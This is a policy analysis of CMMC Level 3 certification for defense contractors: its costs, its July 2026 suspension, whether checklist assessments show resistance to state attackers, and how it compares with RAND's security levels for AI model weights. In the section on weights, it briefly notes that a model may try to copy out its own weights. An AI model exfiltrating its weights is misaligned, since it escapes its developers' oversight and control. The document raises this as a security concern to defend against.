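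| One-time engineering | $2,700,000 | $21,100,000 |
| Yearly engineering ($490,000 or $4,120,000 a year) | $1,470,000 | $12,360,000 |
| Level 3 assessment and yearly affirmations | $12,802 | $44,445 |
| Private Level 2 assessment and yearly affirmations | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| **Total** | **$4,287,472** | **$33,622,213** |

For a missile company with 60 employees, the total works out at about $24,000 per employee per year.

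The company also has to spend most of the $2.7 million before it knows whether it will win a contract, because it needs at least conditional status when the Department makes the award. If it loses, it has wasted the money unless it finds other Level 3 work. If it wins, it may be able to charge part of the cost to its government contracts under the ordinary rules on allowable costs. If it couldn't, and it made a 10% profit on sales, it would need about $43 million of sales over three years to cover the bill.

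### Do the official figures hold up?

The engineering figures come from experts at DIBCAC and the Department's pricing office. The notice gives them as round numbers without a breakdown by requirement, so the best available way to test them is to price one expensive requirement at the Department's own labour rates.

Keeping one analyst on duty in a 24-hour security operations center (SOC) takes five people, who would cost about $564,000 a year at the Department's rate of $54.27 an hour for an IT specialist. That is more than the $490,000 the Department allows for all of a small contractor's yearly engineering. The Department defines yearly engineering as "annually recurring fees and associated labor for technology refresh", which doesn't clearly include analysts' wages.

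The figure is more plausible if the company hires an outside provider, and the Department does assume that small contractors will outsource much of their security. In the earlier example, each of the provider's clients pays for half an analyst, which comes to about $271,000 a year at the Department's rate of $260.28 an hour for outside providers. The company would have $219,000 left for penetration tests, threat intelligence, threat hunting and an incident response team, which is tight but possible. A larger contractor has more room, since two analysts on duty at all times would use only about a quarter of its $4.12 million.

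The assessment estimate for small contractors looks much too low. It allows 18 hours of a director's time to prepare for and take part in the Level 3 assessment, and no time for technical staff, even though the assessors will want to interview administrators and watch them operate the equipment. The Department allows 118 hours of a director's time and 168 hours from an outside provider for the same two steps at Level 2. Using the Level 2 figures would add about $63,000, or only 1.5% of the three-year total, so an error in the engineering figures would matter far more.

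The small-contractor figure is also an average across very different companies. Federal size standards count some manufacturers with more than 1,000 employees as small. A company might pay much less than the average if it confines its Level 3 work to a single design network, or much more if its engineers, factory and test sites all use the same drawings.

Officials have also cited an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses over $7 billion, according to SC Media. That estimate isn't specific to Level 3, so it can't be used to check these figures.

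### What all of them would pay

The total cost for all Level 3 contractors over their first three years is about $11 billion using the 2023 count and about $46 billion using the 2025 count. The number of contractors slightly more than doubles, but the cost more than quadruples because the 2025 count has a higher share of larger contractors, each of which costs almost eight times as much as a small one. The 160 larger contractors in the 2023 count account for nearly half of that year's total, so counting larger contractors more accurately would be the best first step toward a better estimate.

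The Department expected contractors to join over seven years, so these costs would not all come at once. In the second year, it expected 45 small contractors to join at a cost of $145 million, and five larger ones at $130 million. Those amounts include the yearly costs of the few contractors that had joined in the first year.

Based on the 2023 count, Level 3 would cost about $1.3 billion a year once every company had joined the program. That is roughly 27% of the program's yearly cost, for 0.7% of the companies. The share is so high partly because the estimate includes engineering costs only for Level 3.

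The cost of Level 3 is hard to weigh against its benefit. In its 2025 notice, the Department cites an estimate that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, but that covers every industry and every kind of attack. On the lower count, Level 3 would have to prevent an average loss of about $7.4 million per contractor to pay for its first three years. The design of a new missile seeker could easily be worth more than that, but the notice includes no estimate of how often certification would prevent such a theft.

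### The planned phase-in

The Department planned four phases, each starting a year after the last.

| Phase | Planned start | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Not yet required |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Allowed in new contracts, at the Department's discretion |
| 3 | 10 November 2027 | Required in new contracts that warrant it |
| 4 | 10 November 2028 | Full use of all the levels |

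The larger change in the second phase was at Level 2. According to SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*, the phase would have required private assessments in new contracts that warranted them, although the Department could have delayed them until a contract's first option period.

### What the Department suspended in July 2026

On 13 July 2026, Kirsten Davies, the Department's chief information officer, issued a memorandum suspending the second phase and ordering a review of the whole program within 60 days. Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, issued a second memorandum with instructions for program managers and contracting officers, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026).

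The detailed instructions are in the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*:

- **New requirements.** Program managers may ask only for self-assessments, at Level 1 or Level 2. They may not designate Level 3.
- **Open solicitations.** If a program manager has already asked for Level 3, they must remove it from the requirements, and the contracting officer must amend the solicitation as soon as practicable.
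- **Existing contracts.** The contracting officer must remove Level 3 before exercising the next option period, or in the next scheduled administrative change. A contract could therefore keep the requirement on paper for months.

The Department also stopped granting waivers during the review because program managers could no longer ask for the assessments that a waiver would excuse contractors from. Contractors must still meet the 110 basic requirements and report cyber incidents.

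NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* points out that the Department made these changes by memorandum and did not amend the regulations, so the 24 requirements and the Level 3 procedure are still in the CMMC rule. Presumably the Department could start requiring Level 3 again with another memorandum. A contractor could also request a voluntary assessment, as the 2024 notice envisaged, but it is unclear whether DIBCAC would schedule one during the suspension.

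The new procedures also let program managers "require additional cybersecurity protections as commensurate with law and regulation". This sentence is in the paragraph on Level 2 and doesn't mention SP 800-172. Read naturally, it would let the seeker's program manager write threat hunting or a 24-hour SOC into the contract without requiring a Level 3 certificate. It is less clear whether the manager could include all 24 requirements. Doing so would bring back most of the cost the Department wanted to remove.

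Such a clause would also leave open who checks the work. The government assessments that continue cover only the basic requirements in SP 800-171, so the program office would have to take the contractor's word for the rest unless it arranged its own inspection.

### Complaints about Level 2 and Level 3

In the memorandum, as quoted by SmallGovCon, the Department blamed several problems, including "prohibitive compliance costs" and severe shortages of assessors. Government research had suggested that the second phase would drive many businesses out of defense work, SC Media reports. The Department also believed that enforcing the deadlines would directly affect its ability to get new equipment to the armed forces, according to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*.

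On the same day, the Department asked industry for comments by 14 August (Squire Patton Boggs, *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II*). On 9 September Davies said the Department had received more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages. More than half of the respondents supported the pause, and critics of the program stressed the burden on smaller businesses, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Critics also complained that the government marks CUI inconsistently.

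These complaints bear on the two levels quite differently:

| Complaint | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to small companies | About 57,000 small companies would need a private assessment, at about $105,000 each over three years | About 1,300 would pay roughly $4.2 million more each |
| Too few private assessors | Affects every company that needs a private assessment | Affects the same few companies, because they need a Level 2 certificate first |
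| Inconsistent marking of CUI | A company may not know whether it needs Level 2 at all | A company may put the wrong systems in its Level 3 assessment |

The public debate has been almost entirely about Level 2. For example, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) describes a request by an association for university technology staff for more flexible requirements and better access to the Department's experts. The suspended deadline that concerned the association was for Level 2 certification.

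Level 3 seems to have stopped mainly because it was part of the same phase. Its cost per company, about 40 times that of a small company's Level 2 certification, is a serious objection. But the Department could have met most of the complaints by keeping Level 3 for a few programs and suspending private assessments for everyone else. That would have kept the checks on the contractors that state attackers most want to steal from. The Department had expected only about 50 new Level 3 contractors in the second year, and the 92 authorised private firms could surely have assessed those first.

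Katie Arrington, a former acting chief information officer of the Department who helped create CMMC, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. Davies also says cybersecurity remains critical, so the two disagree more about whether the program is a good response to the threat than about the threat itself.

The responses can't settle the matter for either side, because companies chose whether to reply, and those facing a large bill had more reason to write than those that had already paid. A survey by Redspin has the opposite problem, because Redspin sells CMMC assessments and companies that have given up on defense work are unlikely to answer its survey. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most of the survey's respondents were continuing towards Level 2 certification or already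 had it, and that security spending was largely unchanged. The reported results don't cover Level 3.

### Where Level 3 stands in December 2026

The July memoranda did not clearly set a new timetable, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*. The 60 days allowed for the review ended on 11 September, two days after Davies said the Department was still working through the responses. By late October, the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the program's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The outline did not change the rule, and there is no sign that the Department has since decided to restore, rewrite or abolish Level 3.

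The missile company therefore can't tell whether spending $2.7 million now would earn it a status that any contract will require. Its safest investment is the 110 basic requirements, which it must meet with or without Level 3. Among the enhanced requirements, it could start with those it would want anyway, such as the separate design network, and wait for the Department's decision before paying for the rest.

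## Can a requirement-by-requirement assessment show that a network resists a state attacker?

A Level 3 assessment can't by itself show that a network resists a state attacker, because it doesn't require anyone to attack the network the way a state would. It can show that a contractor has the required safeguards and that they work as described. A realistic test attack gives better evidence of resistance, although a network that survives one may still fall to a stronger attacker.

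### The missing premises

NIST wrote the enhanced requirements to help contractors stop, find or contain an APT, but DIBCAC records only whether each requirement's assessment objectives are met.

CMMC defines an assessment as covering whether safeguards are "producing the desired outcome", but the DoD assessment guide counts a requirement's outcome as achieved when the requirement's own objectives are true. For threat hunting, the outcome is that the contractor hunts, whether or not the hunters would find a capable intruder. Ross and colleagues state explicitly in the 2022 procedures, which DIBCAC uses, that the evidence supports a claim of compliance.

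The guide favors testing over reading documents and says most objectives will probably need testing. Its example of a test is watching a demonstration of how a system identifies its users, but an attacker would try to get in without being identified.

Suppose the missile company meets all 24 requirements. Concluding that it resists an APT takes at least five more premises:

| Premise | Does the assessment support it? |
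|---|---|
| The evidence is true of the whole network | Partly: assessors may check only a sample, and they count some documented gaps as met |
| The network stays as it was on the day of the assessment | Weakly: a company official affirms this each year, but the next full assessment may be three years away |
| Each safeguard is strong enough for this attacker | Rarely: few requirements set a standard of strength |
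| The safeguards still work in combination | No: assessors judge the requirements one at a time |
| The attacker has no route that the requirements overlook | No: somebody would have to go looking for one |

All five have to be true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, there would be only about a one in three chance that all of them were.

### What a checklist does well

With a checklist, every assessment team asks the same questions. But two teams of penetration testers could spend a week on the same network, try different attacks and reach opposite conclusions.

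Assessors can still disagree even when they use the same checklist. In Strike Graph's *Why You Could Fail Your CMMC Level 2 C3PAO Audit*, Logan Therrien of the assessment firm Kieri Solutions says two assessors can give the same contractor completely different scores because Level 2 has no standard method for sampling evidence. Suppose three of the missile company's 60 laptops have the wrong settings. An assessor who checks five laptops has a 23% chance of finding at least one of the three, while one who checks 30 has an 88% chance. Using one government team for every Level 3 assessment should make scores more consistent, but the Level 3 procedures don't set a sample size either.

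Specific requirements are also easier to enforce in court. The False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. A court can check whether a company runs a security operations center around the clock. It is harder to prove that a company knowingly lied when it said it could resist a foreign intelligence service, because that is an opinion the company could honestly hold even if it was wrong.

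In False Claims Act cases, the Justice Department often argues that contractors ignored or overlooked weaknesses when assessing themselves, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOD's Cybersecurity Rule May Help Fend Off FCA Claims*. Lawyers quoted there expect an outside assessment to lower a contractor's legal risk if the company is open with its assessors. That is a good reason to get certified, but it also means a certificate can protect a company legally even if its defenses prove too weak.

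The best argument for a requirement-by-requirement assessment is that it closes easy routes into the network. The Cyber AB's *Response to the DoW's "Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden (RFI)"* (2026) ranks multifactor authentication as the most valuable safeguard against the attacks that contractors report most often, and also recommends limiting access, monitoring logs and installing patches. All four are basic requirements. A state attacker can get around them, but needs more time or a better method to do so, and may have to choose between targets.

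Someone also has to check that the safeguards exist. The Cyber AB, which authorises private assessors and so has an interest in their continued use, admits that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the government assessment that followed. It attributes the difference to a conflict of interest among internal staff, because any gap they report may look like their own failure.

A survey of 302 contractors also suggests that self-assessment scores may be unreliable. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the average score rose from 33 to 51 out of 110 in a year, while the share of contractors who were extremely or very confident in their score fell from 89% to 65%. CyberSheath, which published the survey, sells compliance services, and lower confidence may just mean that contractors have become more realistic.

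### How a compliant network can still fail

Checklists work well for fire safety but less well against a state attacker, who can read the CMMC rule, see that it doesn't require decoys or anomaly monitoring, and plan accordingly. The Department can respond only by amending the rule.

Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose an intruder has to get past three safeguards and has an independent 10% chance of getting past each. The chance of getting past all three is 0.1%. If one administrator's account controls all three and the intruder has a 5% chance of stealing it, the overall chance rises to about 5%, even though each safeguard would still pass its own assessment.

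Some safeguards create new ways to attack a network. Software that can quarantine any laptop needs a lot of control over every laptop, so an attacker who takes over the software gains that control. An assessor who checks only whether the software quarantines misconfigured machines will pass it despite this risk.

Companies also prepare for the assessment rather than for an attack. Even the Cyber AB, one of the program's strongest supporters, says it carried out some exercises "solely to satisfy assessment expectations", including risk assessments written to match the wording of the requirements and the keywords assessors wanted. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) points out that a company can have a security plan and still have weak access controls.

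Finally, contractors define part of what they are assessed against. The Department filled in the blanks in the Level 3 requirements, but contractors still decide such things as which software is critical and how to isolate their systems. A company that counts only its operating systems as critical has less software to verify, and so less that can fail verification, than one that also counts its design programs. This freedom is also why the two hypothetical contractors in the discussion of threat hunting could both pass, although only one was searching the right equipment.

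### Davies's remark and the case for keeping outside checks

Davies told a conference on 9 September 2026 that "compliance doesn't equal security." DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* reports that she called compliance a check at one point in time. She wants security checks to be continuous and to keep up with the threat, including attacks that use frontier AI models.

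She is right about the certificate. But the Department suspended the outside assessments and kept the self-assessments, which also check compliance at one point in time and are less reliable. Her argument is a better reason to supplement outside assessments than to stop them.

The main replies were already in print when she spoke. Arrington had written in August that CMMC exists because contractors could promise to follow basic practices without anyone verifying the promise. The Cyber AB argued that the Department has only three options: self-assessment, which has failed; government inspection, which is infeasible at the necessary scale; and private certification. The objection to government inspection is much weaker for Level 3, which covers few enough contractors for it to be realistic.

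Private assessors have asked how the Department will now prove that contractors follow the rules. Davies said this was something "we need to resolve" but would not say where the program is going, according to GovCIO Media's *DOW CIO Says There is 'Work to Do' on CMMC*.

The Cyber AB also wants continuous monitoring, so the two sides agree on more than the quotation suggests. It points out that a contractor that significantly changes a certified network has to pay for a complete new Level 2 assessment, which discourages improvements. It suggests assessing only what has changed. This would help with the second premise in the table, that the network stays as it was. It would help less with the other premises, because a dashboard can show that every setting is correct while an intruder uses an engineer's real account.

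Davies also complained that CMMC never mentions how to make a manufacturing line resilient. Level 3 covers factory equipment, but only to protect CUI. If an attack stopped the missile company's production for a month but didn't expose its drawings, the company could still keep its certificate.

### More exact procedures in Revision 3

NIST's newer assessment procedures, which CMMC hasn't adopted, deal with some of the vagueness. The September 2025 draft by Ross and colleagues has a separate statement for each blank and breaks some requirements into smaller parts. For example, it has five statements on whether automated tools record the creation, modification, enabling, disabling and removal of accounts. An assessor who finds that the tools miss only removals can fail the contractor on that specific statement.

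For dual authorisation, an assessor using the 2022 procedures checks whether the contractor has identified its critical or sensitive operations and employs dual authorisation for them. Under the draft, the assessor checks which commands or other actions need it and whether the contractor *enforces* the rule for them. "Enforces" is the better word, because an administrator can ignore a procedure that nothing enforces.

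More exact wording doesn't always make a requirement stricter. Level 3 allows access only from equipment that the contractor owns, provisions or issues. The corresponding statement in the draft requires the contractor to restrict the use of equipment it doesn't own, but leaves a blank for the restrictions. An agency could fill in the blank with a complete ban or a mild restriction, and if it left the blank empty, the contractor would choose.

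Under the draft, an assessment also still supports a claim of compliance. Better wording makes two assessors more likely to check the same thing, so the first premise in the table is more likely to be true. But none of these changes requires anyone to look for a way around the safeguards.

### The three requirements closest to testing results

Three Level 3 requirements go beyond having safeguards in place. Contractors must run an annual penetration test (3.12.1e), review how effective their safeguards are (3.11.5e) and explain in writing why they chose them (3.11.4e).

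| | Penetration test | Effectiveness review | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The contractor's own team or a hired one | The contractor | The contractor |
| What the assessor must find | The contractor has identified its scanning tools and expert tests, and carries out the testing | It has identified its safeguards, threat intelligence and expected risks, and reviews the safeguards against them | The security plan records or refers to the choice, the reasons and the risk |
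| Can the assessor see the results? | Yes, the test report is on the list of evidence to choose from | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, in the security plan |
| Result needed to pass | None | None | None |

Penetration testing comes closest to answering the question, because testers try to break in. The DoD guide also suggests asking for past test plans, reports and advice on fixes, but no assessment objective depends on what the testers found. If they copied every drawing from the design server in an afternoon, the company would still have met the testing requirement, 3.12.1e. The report would probably cause problems under the basic requirements, which oblige a contractor to plan how it will correct its weaknesses and which DIBCAC may also check.

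The contractor can also make the test easy. The guide doesn't call for testing everything, advises the contractor to define the scope, and tells it to limit what the testers may do. Some limits are justified, because a careless test could damage a milling machine. But a company that leaves out its VPN gateway or forbids phishing would learn nothing about a likely way in.

The guide warns about conflicts of interest when testers report to the network's defenders or work under a contract with the defenders' managers. In its own example, a company's chief information officer manages the contract with outside testers. At a company with 60 employees, that person may well manage the defenders too.

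Level 3 doesn't require red team exercises, in which testers copy the behaviour of real adversaries, though NIST says contractors may add them. An earlier, five-level version of CMMC included periodic red teaming at its upper levels, according to Continuum GRC's *Penetration Testing and CMMC Compliance*. NIST's 2021 list, the source of the present Level 3, has no separate requirement for red teaming.

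**The effectiveness review** can be a desk exercise rather than a test of results. In the guide's example, a team reads about new incidents, notes which weaknesses the attackers used, and looks for similar ones in its own network. The guide also says that contractors should check how their equipment is actually configured, not just what it can do. That check would catch a firewall rule that someone had changed, but it wouldn't reveal that a skilled intruder could get past a correctly configured firewall.

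The written reasons could be useful if they contained claims that somebody could test. Suppose a contractor writes in its security plan, "We chose device certificates because they stop an intruder with a stolen password." Penetration testers could try to log in from their own computer with a real password. The contractor could then record in its effectiveness review whether the reason still holds. Level 3 already requires written reasons, penetration tests and effectiveness reviews, but it doesn't require contractors to connect them.

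### Tests that imitate particular attackers

Financial regulators have gone further. In 2014, the Bank of England launched CBEST, in which one team studies who is likely to attack a particular bank and how, and another team then attacks the bank's live systems the same way. The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires selected financial firms to undergo this kind of test.

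| | Level 3 penetration test | DORA test |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the attacks | The contractor and its testers | The testers, based on intelligence about the firm's likely attackers |
| What they attack | Whatever the contractor puts in scope | Live systems behind critical functions, with a scope that the authority approves |
| Do the defenders know? | The requirement doesn't specify | No, only a small control team knows |
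| Length | The requirement doesn't specify | At least 12 weeks of active attack |
| Frequency | At least once a year | Normally at least once every three years |
| Who sees the results | The contractor, and DIBCAC if it asks | The authority receives a summary and a plan for fixing the problems |

DORA tests also allow "leg-ups". If the testers can't get past the outer defenses, the control team can give them a foothold from which to test the inner ones. This fits NIST's assumption that an APT may get in whatever the defender does. Without a leg-up, a missile company whose VPN gateway held for 12 weeks would not learn how well it contains an intruder.

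DORA doesn't set a pass mark either. The authority attests that the firm carried out the test properly, not that it withstood the attack. The test is valuable because the firm learns about weaknesses that it then has to fix.

The main objection to copying these schemes is cost. Large banks can afford months of attack testing by experts, but The Cyber AB says contractors often skip such testing because it is expensive. The Cyber AB wants CMMC to include the testing only if the Department makes affordable testers available, for instance through a vetted list with shared costs.

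### Five months inside a federal agency

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defense agency, attacks organisations with their agreement and publishes some of the results. In a July 2024 advisory, it described its SILENTSHIELD exercise, in which it imitated a state attacker against a civilian federal agency in early 2023. The target's defenders had no warning and did not detect CISA's team for about five months.

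The team first got in through a known, unpatched flaw in a web server. It told its contacts at the agency about the flaw, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the patch and didn't thoroughly investigate the affected servers. The team gained control of one part of the network but found no credentials there for the Windows part.

The team got into the Windows network by phishing. There it found a password file that a former employee had left in a shared folder. Two of the accounts had very broad privileges, and nobody had changed their passwords in more than eight years. The team used these accounts to take over the whole Windows network and then moved into partner organisations' networks.

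According to CISA, the agency failed to notice because it collected and analysed its logs poorly, its security staff worked in separate teams that had trouble coordinating, and its detection relied too heavily on known signs of attack.

The case supports both sides of the argument. Federal agencies must follow rules based on SP 800-53, the source of SP 800-172, yet CISA still got in. But a careful assessor could have found the unpatched server or the old passwords, so inadequate checking was partly to blame. The password file is stronger evidence for attack tests. An assessor who samples a few shared folders would probably miss it, but the attackers went looking for it because they needed a password.

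CISA's other published exercises also had mixed results. In 2022 its team moved through a large infrastructure operator's network undetected, even when it tried to provoke a response, but a multifactor login prompt kept it out of one sensitive system. At another organisation, the team got in through a backdoor that an earlier security tester had left behind. These cases can't be used to estimate a success rate, because CISA chooses which ones to publish.

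### How much a failed attack proves

Suppose a test team attacks the missile company once and fails. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 95%. After ten independent failures, it could be as high as 26%. At that rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have a 78% chance of getting in at least once.

Those figures assume an attacker no better than the testers. To say anything about a stronger one, we have to assume how much stronger it is. Suppose half of all contractors have strong networks and half have weak ones:

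- Against a strong network, each attack by the test team has a 10% chance of success, and the state attacker's whole campaign has a 30% chance.
- Against a weak network, the chances are 80% and 95%.

| Evidence | Chance that the network is strong | Chance that the state attacker fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 38% |
| One failed test attack | 82% | 58% |
| Ten failed test attacks | More than 99.9% | 70% |
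| One successful test attack | 11% | 12% |

The first failed attack is quite informative. The next nine together add only 12 points to the probability that the network resists a state attacker, because by then the network is almost certainly strong, and a state attacker beats even a strong network 30% of the time. More tests by the same team can't raise that probability above 70%. Raising it further would take better testers, more time or a head start. In practice, ten attacks by one team are also less informative than ten independent ones, because the team will tend to miss the same things every time.

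In the same model, if 90% of strong networks and 60% of weak ones could get a certificate, having one would raise the estimated chance that the state attacker fails from 38% to only 44%. If just 10% of weak networks could get one, the chance would rise to 64%, a larger increase than a single failed test attack would give. So passing a checklist could be good evidence of resistance, depending on what share of weak networks can pass it. The Department hasn't published an estimate of that share.

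### Attacking contractors that have passed

The Department could test whether certified contractors resist attack better than uncertified ones. The Cyber AB counts about 2,000 contractors that have earned Level 2 certificates since early 2025. A government red team could attack 30 of them, with their agreement, and 30 similar contractors without certificates. If the two groups were equally secure, a difference as large as 18 break-ins in the certified group and 27 in the other would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Careful companies may be more likely to get certified, so attacking the same companies before and after they prepare for certification would be a better test.

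The Department could test every Level 3 contractor with a realistic attack. It expected about 50 contractors to join in the second year, at a total cost to them of $275 million. If each test cost $500,000, testing all 50 would add $25 million, or 9%.

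## How do these requirements compare with the protection levels proposed for AI model weights?

A network that meets only the CMMC Level 3 requirements falls somewhat short of SL3, the third of five security levels proposed in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). SL3 should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop state attackers, and they include protections that CMMC Level 3 lacks completely, such as a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the network.

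### Why weights are different from documents

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring.

The missile company has thousands of drawings. Engineers read them on their screens, the factory cuts parts from them and suppliers receive copies, so a spy has many places to look and can learn something from each. An AI developer's weights are effectively one very large file, and a thief who gets a tenth of it can't run the model. RAND wrote in 2024 that leading models were terabytes in size, and cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. Newer models have long since exceeded both figures.

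Model weights are in some ways easier to guard than engineering drawings, because engineers have to see the drawings they work on and almost nobody has to see the weights. Researchers and customers can send the model questions and get answers through an interface that never releases the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how tightly to restrict access. Some thought weights couldn't be secure unless developers cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. In May 2025, a speaker in the talk *Security* said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which is looser than either view.

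In other ways the weights are harder to protect. They are in use all the time and on many machines at once, because customers expect answers at any hour and a large model doesn't fit on one chip. A customer can also copy some of the model's ability without access to the weights, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. The model itself may also try to copy its weights out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a form of insider threat, though the draft has no measures aimed specifically at it.

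### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND sorts attackers by skill and resources into five operational capacity (OC) classes, OC1 to OC5. Each security level should stop the class with the same number.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, commercial security products |
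| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, decoys, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output, protection of weights in use, four independent layers |
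| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network except for production use, mathematical verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods of obtaining weights, from stolen passwords to a military takeover. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND then generally placed each defense in the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly use the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods are probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defense against those methods.

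The number of layers increases with the strength of the attacker. If a state had an independent 80% chance of getting past each layer, it would have a 64% chance of getting past two layers, 41% for four and 17% for eight. As with the contractor's safeguards, this calculation doesn't hold if one administrator's account controls several layers.

RAND's experts agreed on most of SL1 and SL2 and argued over the details of SL3. Some questioned whether the highest levels made sense, either because they thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker or because they thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies.

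### What RAND takes from NIST and CMMC

RAND's SL3 list includes the measures in SP 800-171 "or equivalent" and "future implementation" of those in CMMC Level 3. It doesn't mention SP 800-172, the source of Level 3's enhanced requirements. RAND presumably wrote "future" because the Defense Department published the current CMMC rule in October 2024, months after RAND's report.

The higher levels refer to stricter government rules. SL4 calls for FedRAMP High, the most demanding set of requirements for cloud services that hold unclassified federal data. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to what Top Secret information in special compartments receives. Even people with a Top Secret clearance need separate permission to see that information.

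RAND places CMMC Level 3 at SL3, a level meant to stop criminals and insiders, although NIST wrote the underlying requirements to defend against state attackers. Meeting CMMC Level 3 isn't sufficient for SL3, because it is one of about 40 measures that RAND adds at that level.

### The newest versions

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI companies, data center operators and chip makers among the participants. The group's goal is that by 2028 or 2029, AI companies will be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

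The draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, covers only work that companies must start years in advance, such as constructing buildings and getting security features designed into chips. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

Like SP 800-172, the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is based on SP 800-53. It contains about 40 controls, nearly all from SP 800-53, with added instructions for AI companies. Several of these controls also appear in the 2025 draft of SP 800-172 Revision 3, including dual authorisation, inspection of components and protection of boot firmware. Another shared control is diversity, which CMMC Level 3 omits. The SL5 draft applies it to every connection between sites, where traffic must pass through two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier.

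RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends its scale to the research ideas behind the models. It identifies 44 ways to steal these ideas and proposes five "insight security levels" against the same five classes of attacker. The ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and a spy may learn one by glancing at a screen. In this respect they are much more like missile drawings than model weights are, so SP 800-172 is probably a better starting point for protecting an AI company's research than for protecting its models.

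In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach the top level. He warns that AI models will increasingly make attackers with few resources more capable. If so, a criminal group may become able to do what RAND's experts in 2024 thought only a state could do, and a network built to SL3 would no longer stop it.

### Comparison by function

The catalogue column below follows the September 2025 draft of Revision 3 by Ross and colleagues. RAND's levels are cumulative, so SL5 also includes every measure listed under SL4. "SL3" in brackets marks a measure that SL4 inherits from that level, and "draft" marks a measure from Thiergart and colleagues.

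| Function | CMMC Level 3 | Full SP 800-172 catalogue | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Physical, logical or both | Also separate subnetworks and isolated security tools | Isolated weight storage with few means of communication | Completely isolated network, except for production use |
| Two-person control | None | Critical operations, system changes, audit records, wiping media, deleting backups | Several people approve sensitive access to weights (SL3) | Two authorised people present at all times in secure areas (draft) |
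| Insider vetting | Basic screening, and a response to adverse information | Access agreements, citizenship checks, identity proofing | Advanced insider threat program, occasional integrity tests | Protection equivalent to Top Secret; five vetting tiers (draft) |
| Hunting and monitoring | Threat hunting, 24-hour SOC | Also decoys, behaviour analysis, alerts on unusual account use | Anomaly detection across logs that hardware protects; decoys (SL3) | Intensive monitoring of people with the most access (draft) |
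| Hardware and supply chain | Risk plan; signatures or a root of trust for critical software | Provenance, inspection, counterfeit checks, supplier diversity | Audited hardware, strict list of permitted software | Only in-house or extremely reliable suppliers |
| Limits on outgoing data | Rules on what may leave, not how much | More detailed filters, still no limit on amount | Hardware limit on output rate | Hardware limit around every group of machines that holds weights (draft) |
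| Protection of weights in use | None | Protection of memory from unauthorised code | Confidential computing, when available | Weights decrypted only inside the AI chip (draft) |
| Physical and emission security | Locks, escorts and visitor logs; nothing on emissions | Also alarms and surveillance; nothing on emissions | More guards, a ban on devices nearby, protection from simple emission attacks | Shielded rooms and racks (draft); noise and delays that mask signals |
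| Attack testing | Penetration test at least once a year | Penetration tests, independent assessors | Manual and automated attempts to steal the weights | A search for flaws that nobody has reported |

The full SP 800-172 catalogue closes much of the gap on two-person control, decoys and supply chain security. The largest gaps are in limiting the amount of outgoing data, protecting weights in use and controlling emissions from equipment, where the catalogue has little or nothing. NIST's control library, SP 800-53, has controls for preventing data theft and for emissions, and the SL5 draft uses both, but NIST didn't make either one a separate requirement in SP 800-172.

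In an emission attack, someone nearby picks up the radio signals a computer gives off and may be able to reconstruct part of what it is processing. The SL5 draft therefore calls for windowless rooms with radio shielding, wired equipment only, and interlocking doors that stop anyone from following an authorised person in. The racks that process protected models need 100 decibels of shielding, which lets through one ten-billionth of the signal's power. The missile company could reasonably leave out these protections, since a spy could get a drawing more easily with a stolen password.

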